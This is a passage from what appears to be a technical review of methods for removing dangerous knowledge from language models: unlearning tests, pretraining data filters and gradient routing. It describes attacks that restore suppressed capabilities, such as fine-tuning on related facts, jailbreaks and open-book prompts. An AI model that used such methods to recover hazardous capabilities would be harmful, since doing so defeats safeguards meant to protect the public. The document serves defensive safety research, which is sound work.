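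Researchers also test for removal by fine-tuning the model on harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles. If the knowledge that was meant to be removed returns, it must have been in the model already, because the new text didn't contain it. Activation steering doesn't need this test when someone has the weights, because they can run the model without the steering.

### The split test

Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish hidden knowledge from newly taught knowledge. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization began in 1948, and nobody could work out from general knowledge that it was not 1949. If the true year had been 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the model's weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the resulting weights no longer depend on which year is correct:

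$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the original weights, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $I$ mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the split test looks for evidence of it:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
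2. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Apply unlearning to both groups.
4. Fine-tune the model on T only.
5. Test the model on V.

One way to test whether unlearning removed facts from a model's weights is to fine-tune the model on some of those facts (T) and then ask it about the others (V). If it can answer questions about V, those facts must have survived in the weights, because the fine-tuning did not teach them. The test works because unlearning often trains a model to withhold all facts of a certain kind, and fine-tuning on T reverses this for the facts in V as well. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, T held 628 facts and V held 157.

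Two checks support the design of the split test. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, took a model that had never seen them, and fine-tuned it on the T group. Its score on V reached at most 31.2 percent, so learning some birthdays gave little help with the others. They also built a model that they knew still contained the birthdays it was trained to suppress. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them. Its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35 percent, and the split test brought it back up to 83 percent.

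Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T}}{\text{original model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T}}$$

The recovery rate does not fall to zero when removal is complete, because a model can still guess. If the original model scores 60 percent on four-option questions, an unlearned model that knows nothing will score about 25 percent, so its recovery rate will be about 42 percent (25/60).

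*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design with 80 percent of the facts in T. It reports accuracy before and after retraining, and the gap between the two. The gap is misleading on its own, because a treatment that barely lowers accuracy leaves little to recover and so has a small gap.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the split test has limits. If unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts may not expose the others. The test also doesn't suit skills. Programming, for example, doesn't divide into independent pieces, so training on one half would teach the other. This is a serious limitation for dangerous capabilities, which usually combine facts with skills such as troubleshooting.

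### Compute cost and access for trusted users

The compute a method needs includes any extra training and any extra work each time the model runs. It also depends on how many versions of the model the developer wants. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1 percent of the compute used for training, but a developer who wants one model without virology and another without cybersecurity must filter and pretrain twice.

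Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and approved users, such as virology researchers and security professionals, the original. Roland and colleagues keep each subject in a separate part of the network that the developer can switch on or off, so four subjects allow 16 combinations. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a restricted database, since the model can learn from information in its prompt.

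To compare these options, a developer would check that the capability returns in full for the trusted user, that restoring it doesn't worsen the model's performance on other subjects, and that nobody else can restore it. The last condition rules out releasing the switched-off parts with an open-weight model.

### Why no test can certify absence

Deeb and Roger define the ideal measurement as the accuracy that the best possible attack could achieve:

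$$\max_{\text{attack}} \;\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U(\theta))\big)$$

A real test tries only a few attacks, and each one gives a minimum for this quantity. A successful attack shows that the capability is present, provided that the attack didn't teach it. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

A weak attack can easily make a capability look gone when it isn't. In early tests, Li and colleagues ran a program that searches for jailbreaks against an unlearned model, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The program got the answers from the untreated model in under 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They took this as evidence that the unlearning had done more than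 hide the knowledge. But Deeb and Roger report that hand-written jailbreaks extracted harmful information from models treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method from the same group, even though probes fail on those models too.

An attack's success can depend on its settings and on whether it is combined with other attacks, as well as on its type. Deeb and Roger defeated one defence against fine-tuning by trying more learning rates and training lengths. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with an open-book prompt. A claim that a capability has been removed should therefore specify the data, computing power and effort of the attacker it covers.

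Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard to reach may be enough for safety, but they note that this is difficult to measure and that researchers have overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

Outsiders can run fewer of these tests than the developer can. With only chatbot access, they can reword questions and supply documents. To run retraining or split tests, they need the weights or a fine-tuning service that allows such data. To calculate a compute ratio, they also need the untreated model's loss throughout training, which only the developer has. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that some companies said they filtered training data for safety, but none described their methods, how much they removed or precisely what effect it had. Deeb and Roger ask researchers to release their treated models and code so that others can attack them. A company that keeps its weights secret could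 instead give auditors private access, and Barez and colleagues recommend audits with several levels of access.

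## Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering, the most direct way to keep a model from learning about a subject, deletes text on that subject before training begins. Researchers have tested it on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It only works if someone can recognise the dangerous text in advance.

### The case for never teaching a capability

Refusal training and input filters only suppress knowledge that is already in the weights. On EleutherAI's blog, O'Brien and colleagues argue that such suppression could plausibly work only while people use the model through an interface the developer monitors. Rathi and Radford argue that ordinary training doesn't organise a model so that a developer could cut out one capability afterwards. Neither problem arises if the model never learned the capability.

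This argument also depends on where dangerous knowledge comes from. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific and engineering facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data. A model can't work out which mutation let a particular virus spread through the air from unrelated text such as recipes or court records. If only a few documents in a hundred discuss such things, a developer can delete them and lose little else.

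The case for filtering out knowledge doesn't extend to bad behaviour, which takes no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models, each with 1.7 billion weights. Other researchers had trained one of them on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. That model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and a prompt full of bad examples was more likely to make it misbehave.

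### The Deep Ignorance filter

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages, so that most documents would need only a cheap check.

The first stage is a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on subjects related to biological threats, then judged whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if threat-related papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences in a collection that also included general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, including specific ones such as "filoviruses" and broad ones such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data.

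The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a document contains threat-related knowledge. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite some as lectures, exams and magazine articles to help the classifier recognise the same content in other kinds of document. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk's estimated probability is above a threshold of 0.0105, a little over 1 percent.

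O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with three sentences. One, about the philosopher Albert Camus, contains no blocked term and passes at once. Another, which advises covering your cough to avoid spreading pathogens, contains a blocked term, but the classifier approves it. The third begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen and fails both checks.

They then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, included much more scientific and instructional text. Their "strong filter" uses only the blocklist and deletes every document it flags in both stages. This removed 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of annealing documents. Their "weak filter" is the same in pretraining but adds the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96 percent of documents.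 They repeated a little text in the filtered models' training data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

Even the most expensive option, running both stages on all the data, added only about 0.83 percent to the computation that training required.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tried all four combinations of filters. The biology scores below come from the two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test, where random guessing scores about 25 percent. The general score averages four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

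| Filter in pretraining, then in annealing | Biology, options shown | Biology, no options | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist, blocklist (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, both stages (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages, both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages, blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the questions came without answer options, all four filtered models scored about as well as guessing. With options they did better, and filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The remaining margin could come from surviving knowledge or from skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain why the remaining margin disappears without answer options.

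They also checked whether unfamiliarity with the question format explained the filtered models' lower scores. When they trained the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 more multiple-choice examples, both gained about two points and the gap stayed the same. The filtered models therefore most likely scored lower because they lack biology knowledge.

The general scores show no clear damage, but they are too erratic to rule out a small loss. The weakly filtered model's average rose by 1.8 points, almost entirely because of a seven-point jump on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing virology papers is unlikely to explain so large a gain on that test. On the knowledge test MMLU, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points and the weak filter hardly lowered it.

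All of these models were also fairly weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half the questions in the full WMDP biology test correctly. On the version without shortcuts, that model scored 43 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 65 percent. A model that learns more from its data might also learn more from whatever a filter misses.

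### How accurate the filter was

Two numbers describe a filter's accuracy:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all hazardous documents}}$$

A filter with low precision discards good data, while one with low recall leaves hazardous data in the training set. On a labelled test set made up of research collections, the blocklist had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 58 percent. When the researchers added web documents labelled by another model to the test set, recall stayed at 98 percent and precision fell to 44 percent.

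Precision on real training data is probably much lower, because hazardous documents are far rarer on the web than in the larger test set, where they made up more than a third of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues did not label enough real data to measure precision there, but they also tested a filter that removed a document only if the blocklist flagged it and the classifier rated it more likely than not to be hazardous. That filter removed just 0.94 percent of pretraining documents. If the classifier is roughly right, almost nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed were harmless.

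Random samples of what the weak filter removed support this suspicion. They include a page about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The researchers say they deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. This was acceptable when the filter removed only a few percent of the data, but a developer who filtered ten subjects this imprecisely could lose a large part of the collection.

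The recall figure is also limited because it measures only how well the blocklist finds documents similar to the papers that supplied its terms. A hazardous forum post in another language, or one that uses slang for laboratory equipment, might contain none of those terms. The near-chance scores suggest that the filter caught most of what the test covers, but they don't show whether it caught other hazardous material.

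### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic with a broader target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six kinds of classifier, from a simple search for the names of dangerous things to a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag.

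They had no labelled documents, so they made some by asking Claude to answer harmless science questions and dangerous ones. The instructed Claude did best on these, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which equals 1 only if both are perfect. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan all the training data.

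Chen and colleagues then combined the two models in one filter, with the small model flagging suspicious documents and the large one checking them. But a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real training documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to compare classifiers. A filter's score on a labelled test set can therefore be a poor predictor of its effect in pretraining.

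They chose the small model alone. Filtering with it reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Since guessing would score 25 percent, they describe this as a one-third reduction:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Performance on harmless science, general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. The reduction is real but modest, and the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. The researchers tried several thresholds and this result comes from one of them, so it may slightly overstate the benefit. The experiment adds to *Deep Ignorance* by providing evidence that a developer of leading models can build such a filter into its own pretraining process without obvious harm to ordinary skills.

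### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both of these filters keep or delete whole documents, but a model can learn from much shorter passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from occasional snippets in its English training documents. To remove all the French, a document filter would also have to delete a lot of English.

Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens. Each token needs a label, and people can't label billions of words by hand. They got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic. They used an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another classified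 the descriptions as medical or not. After discarding unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.

Let $z_{ik}$ be the activation of medical feature $k$ on token $i$, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be that feature's average and standard deviation. A token counts as medical if at least two features satisfy

$$z_{ik} \ge \mu_k + 4\sigma_k$$

The procedure then checks the neighbours of each medical token and adds any on which at least one medical feature is active at all. It repeats this until nothing changes. This second step catches whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" is an obviously medical word, but a model can learn some medicine from the whole phrase.

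Running a model with 9 billion weights over all the training data would take too much computation, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a more efficient classifier to predict the labels. Because the words after an ambiguous term such as "virus" can show whether it refers to medicine or computing, they trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined activations. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for a larger off-the-shelf model of the type that O'Brien and colleagues used.

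The developer can then treat the medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves them in the text but ignores them when scoring the model's predictions:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, and $m_i$ is 0 if that token is medical and 1 otherwise. Replacement, which Rathi and Radford call removal, also ignores predictions of medical tokens, but it swaps those tokens for placeholders in the model's input.

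### One document through both filters

Suppose a developer wants a model without medical knowledge. A 1,000-token magazine article describes a greenhouse that grows vegetables in water, but one 40-token sentence in it explains how salmonella makes people ill.

A document classifier gives the article a single score, which will be low because 96 percent of the text is about growing vegetables. The article therefore stays in the training data, and the model trains on the medical sentence. The developer can lower the threshold to catch articles like this one, but will then also lose the 960 tokens about the greenhouse.

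A token classifier scores each token separately and, if it works perfectly, marks only the 40 tokens. With loss masking, the model is never scored on predicting "salmonella", but the word is still in its input when it predicts the next sentence. If that sentence is about washing lettuce, the model may learn that salmonella has something to do with lettuce. Replacing the 40 tokens with placeholders prevents the model from learning that connection, but the model then has to predict the next sentence with a gap in the text before it.

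| Treatment | Medical tokens the model learns to predict | Medical tokens it reads | Other tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter keeps the article | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Document filter deletes the article | 0 | 0 | 960 |
| Loss masking | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real classifiers make mistakes, so the practical advantage is smaller. Rathi and Radford measured it by training models with 521 million weights at many thresholds, filtering between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same rise in loss on medical text, token filtering consistently caused a smaller rise on biology text.

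### What happens as models grow

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the largest model, replacement caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods, because unfiltered models improved more with size at predicting medical text than filtered models did.

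The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in unrelated subjects. The two filters differed much less on the exams than in the slowdown, partly because scores have little room to fall below chance. The difference was clearer in written answers to common health questions. Another model judged the token-filtered models' answers, which included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", to be much worse than those of the document-filtered model.

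Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, retested both filters on models with up to about 1 billion weights. They measured how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. In their largest model, document filtering raised it by 1.27 in medicine and 0.44 in biology, and token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering had a stronger effect, but with both filters the loss rose about three times as much in medicine as in biology. This gives less support to the idea that token filtering is more precise, but doesn't refute it, because Glarou and Jaggi, unlike Rathi and Radford, did not adjust the two filters to remove equal amounts of medical knowledge.

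They mainly argue that any filter relies on a guess about which texts teach a capability, so some of those texts will get through. They therefore combined document filtering with a second step. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to be worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents. This raised the loss by 4.09 in medicine and only 0.59 in biology, and it made the knowledge considerably slower to restore by fine-tuning than filtering alone did. However, this method shows the model some of the material that filtering is meant to withhold, and it resembles unlearning during pretraining.

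Filtering also had a larger effect in larger protein language models. These models train on the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. As model size increased over that range, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins.

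The results behind these averages varied by virus family. At the largest size, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. Predictions for the influenza family barely changed. The filter was selective between viral and non-viral proteins, but it did not protect equally against the viruses that might worry a biosecurity expert. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that restoring the lost performance would cost at most about $80 in computing time.

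### Noisy labels

Errors in the labels weaken filtering quickly. Rathi and Radford's classifier already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11 percent of tokens. To simulate a worse one, they reversed a random share $r$ of its decisions, which gives an error rate of

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

where $a = 0.89$ is the classifier's accuracy. Reversing 5 percent of the decisions raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. The first few errors did the most damage to the slowdown, and further errors mattered less and less.

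A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the filter's threshold, which removes nearly all medical text along with a good deal of harmless text. Large models can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, although Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering made performance somewhat worse in all areas. Token classifiers also performed well when trained on crude labels. A large token classifier trained on labels from a small, weak classifier became more accurate than the weak one, but a large document classifier did not.

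These tests are encouraging about random errors, but a real filter's errors are more likely to follow a pattern, such as missing everything in a particular language. The model could then learn the subject from the texts the filter misses.

It is also unclear how developers would label data for the most capable models. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the strongest model in the world has no stronger one to label its data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists related unknowns, including whether models that learn more from each example will need increasingly extensive filtering, and whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved as harmless.

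### Filtering and curation

A developer can filter training data by collecting everything available and deleting what looks dangerous. The developer could instead list the abilities the model should have and gather only data that teaches them. Overlooking some kind of document is usually safer with the second approach, because the model then lacks a useful ability, which users will report, whereas overlooking one when filtering leaves a hazard in the data.

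But choosing data for useful abilities can also give a model dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford trained on a collection selected for its educational value because models trained on ordinary web text did poorly on medical exams. O'Brien and colleagues devoted about 30 percent of their annealing data to academic text, partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on the biological-risk questions. A developer who wants a model to be good at science will probably need a filter as well. Starting from a list of abilities makes more sense for a specialised model, where the list is short.

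Other proposals select training data to shape a model's behaviour. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a forum post, suggests curating text according to the developer's chosen principles, and argues that filters for toxic text often remove valuable data. Filtering toxic text did little for the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested, so using data selection to shape behaviour needs its own evidence.

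O'Brien and colleagues also had a model rewrite the threat-related papers with wrong facts, and added these versions to the annealing data in place of what they had deleted. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and scores on the real questions often rose. They suspect the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Objections

Censors can also use filters. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a keyword filter can remove text about a historical event as easily as text about a pathogen, and that someone who filters a public dataset can influence every model that other people train on it. This is a good reason to ask developers what they delete, but a published list of everything a good biosecurity filter removed would be a ready-made collection of hazardous documents. O'Brien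 and colleagues withheld theirs for that reason. A developer could still publish its definitions, the share of data removed and the filter's error rates.

Few developers filter knowledge out of their training data, and the clearest examples are specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Disclosures for general models tend to be vaguer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that the developer removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

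If filtering misses hazardous material, correcting the mistake is expensive because the model must be pretrained again. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models in about five days on 128 high-end chips, and a research group might be able to repeat a run of that size. The developer of a leading model would instead have to rely on unlearning or on safeguards outside the model.

Filtering also produces a single model that lacks the removed knowledge for everyone, including trusted users who may need it. Rathi and Radford reply that the developer can make a second, more capable model for those users by training the filtered model on the deleted material, which takes far less compute than a new pretraining run. This approach doesn't help a developer who has already trained a model on the unfiltered data and now wants a version that knows less.

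## Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Localised removal eases two drawbacks of filtering: the filter has to catch nearly all the virology text, and no user gets a model that knows virology. With localised removal, the model trains on the virology text too, but the training software controls which weights learn from which text. The developer can then delete the weights that learned virology, or keep them for a vetted laboratory.

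In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) note that attempts to identify which parts of an ordinarily trained network perform a given task have had only modest success. They propose deciding where in the network to store knowledge before the model learns it.

### Gradient routing

To decide how to adjust each weight, the training software works backwards from the loss and calculates a gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient routing alters only this backward calculation. The developer supplies a mask for each piece of text, and the mask determines which parts of the network learn from it:

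$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{v \to u}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is one unit of the network, and the sum runs over the units $u$ that receive its output. The tildes mark gradients after masking, and $\alpha_{v \to u}$ is the mask's value on the connection from $v$ to $u$. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If an $\alpha$ is 0, the model learns nothing from the text through that connection but still uses the connection to make its prediction.

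Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They added units to the model, used stories that mention trees, forests or woodland to train mainly those units, and then deleted them. When they labelled only some of the tree stories, the method raised the loss on such stories more than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed to the added units. When they labelled all the tree stories, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain.

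They then trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to a small group of units. Deleting the group raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text associated with the WMDP benchmark and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A little retraining on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology text, but only 0.03 higher on web text. The group held a disproportionate share of the biology knowledge, but the rest of the model had come to depend on it.

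### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the procedure so that the rest of the model learns to work without the deletable weights. Its method, Selective Gradient Masking, applies to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a block of hidden units that processes each token separately. In the largest test, the researchers designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer for the forget domain.

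The developer sorts the training text into three groups. Forget text and retain text are the documents that a classifier labels with confidence, and everything else stays unlabelled. Each group gets its own treatment:

| Text | Forward pass (prediction) | Backward pass (learning) | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Whole model | Gradients of unmarked weights set to zero | Marked only |
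| Retain | Marked weights set to zero | Ordinary | Unmarked only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Ordinary | All |

Let $\theta_F$ be the marked weights, $\theta_R$ the unmarked ones, $\ell$ the loss on a text $x$, and $\eta$ the size of each adjustment. In simplified form, the updates for forget text and retain text are

$$\text{forget:}\quad \theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_F}\, \ell(x;\, \theta_F, \theta_R)$$

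$$\text{retain:}\quad \theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_R}\, \ell(x;\, 0, \theta_R)$$

After training, the developer sets $\theta_F = 0$ permanently.

Suppose the developer wants to remove knowledge of biology, and the next forget example is "Ribosomes build proteins". The whole model processes the first two words and gives "proteins" a probability of 2 percent, for a loss of 3.9. The software calculates gradients for all the weights but discards the gradients for the unmarked weights, so only the marked weights change. Next time, the model might give "proteins" a probability of 3 percent.

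The next retain example is "Napoleon was born in Corsica". This time the software sets the marked weights to zero before the model predicts. With only the unmarked weights, the model gives "Corsica" a probability of 5 percent, for a loss of 3.0, and the software updates only those weights to reduce the loss. It then restores the marked weights for later examples.

Deleting the marked weights at the end puts the model in the same state as when it was trained on the sentence about Napoleon. It should therefore handle such sentences as well as before, but it loses whatever the marked weights contributed to the sentence about ribosomes.

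Selective Gradient Masking also applies its mask at a different point from the earlier method. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations. This also disturbs the gradients of weights in earlier layers, and it still lets forget text change some weights that the developer will keep. Shilov and colleagues calculate every gradient normally and discard the unwanted ones just before the update.

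### Absorption

If the classifier fails to label another sentence about ribosomes, all the weights can learn from it. The whole model would learn some biology if a filter made the same mistake.

Cloud and colleagues argue that much less of this knowledge reaches the unmarked weights under gradient routing. Training on labelled biology text has already built useful features in the marked weights. These features are also active on the missed sentence and help predict it, which leaves a smaller error for the rest of the network to correct. The unmarked weights therefore learn less from the sentence, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

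In one demonstration, researchers routed only the token "California" to a single number among a model's activations. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Absorption did not occur in DEMix, an older design that runs only one specialised module per layer on each text. This fits the explanation, because a module that isn't running can't help predict a mislabelled example.

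Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still gets through. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. This came to 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

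$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With localised removal, leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. If this continues, localised removal's advantage over filtering would grow with model size, since larger models may learn more from each document a filter misses.

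Shilov and colleagues examined the gradients directly and found only part of the expected pattern. Spanish text changed the marked weights far more than English text did, but the unmarked weights received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size.

The missing labels in the Spanish test were also a random sample, whereas a real classifier might miss everything written in a certain style. Roland and colleagues list such systematic errors as an open question. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses it for behaviours learned from rewards, using monitors with systematic blind spots on models with up to 8 billion weights. A similar test for dangerous knowledge would need a classifier that misses a whole class of hazardous documents.

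### Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology

In the bilingual test, Selective Gradient Masking removed Spanish better than filtering did whenever some Spanish text lacked a label. With 1 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, it came close to a perfect filter. However, it also weakened the model's English, which was about as good as the filtered model's after 80 percent of its training. If a filter could find every Spanish story, a developer would have no reason to accept the weaker English.

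For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. The forget domain was the 3.7 percent of the text that Wikipedia's topic classifier labels as biology. They added no artificial errors, since articles on other subjects already contain some biology. They compared the method with a weak filter, which deletes the biology articles, and a strict one, which also deletes articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

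The results are expressed as compute penalties. A penalty of 38 percent means that an untreated model could reach the same loss with 38 percent less computation. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Treatment | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

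The paper gives the general penalty as 5 percent in some places and 6 percent in others. The filtered models have negative penalties because they were trained on less text with the same amount of computation, so more of that computation went to articles on general subjects.

On biology, 95 percent corresponds to a slowdown of about 20-fold for the filters, and 99 percent to about 100-fold for Selective Gradient Masking. But the method also damaged neighbouring subjects considerably more than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues argue that it still gives a better trade-off, because at any given loss on the retained subjects, its loss on biology is higher. They found the same pattern when they removed military history and warfare instead.

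Deletion can make a model assign very low probabilities to certain words, which would raise the loss even if the model still had the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted a small correction for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss. The remaining rise in loss was spread widely across the biology text. The model also relearned biology about as slowly as the model trained on strictly filtered data.

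### Access for trusted users

In principle, one training run with Selective Gradient Masking produces both a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else.

The version that removed biology best also learned biology poorly. Its compute penalty on biology was 85 percent even before deletion, because so few weights could learn from biology text. Shilov and colleagues then marked more hidden units and let biology text update some shared weights. This reduced the penalty before deletion to 30 percent, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion to 88 percent. Letting biology text update more of the model improves the trusted version but leaves more biology knowledge in the public version.

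Roland and colleagues designed their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), for trusted access. They point out that developers now often restrict access to a model as a whole, so a customer gets either every capability or a model that is weaker overall. With GRAM, a vetted biosecurity laboratory could get a model that has virology knowledge but not cybersecurity knowledge.

GRAM adds a small module for each forget domain to the block of hidden units in every layer. The original block, called the core, always runs. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to this part of a layer, its output is

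$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the general weights, which include the core and the attention heads, learn only some of the time. In the tests on dual-use subjects, Roland and colleagues let the general weights learn from forget-domain text half the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, simplifies this step by describing the general weights as frozen.

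This probability controls the trade-off between keeping some topics and removing others. When Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 in a test on children's stories, the compute ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics they kept, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 for topics they removed.

The software sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module during training on general text, so the core learns to work with or without modules. If it does this on every general batch, however, the core comes to depend on having a module and performs much worse when all of them are off.

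### From children's stories to dual-use subjects

The smallest GRAM model had 26 million weights and trained on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics got their own modules. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separately filtered models and with LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning. The figures are compute ratios, where 1 matches an untreated model:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
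|---|---|---|---|
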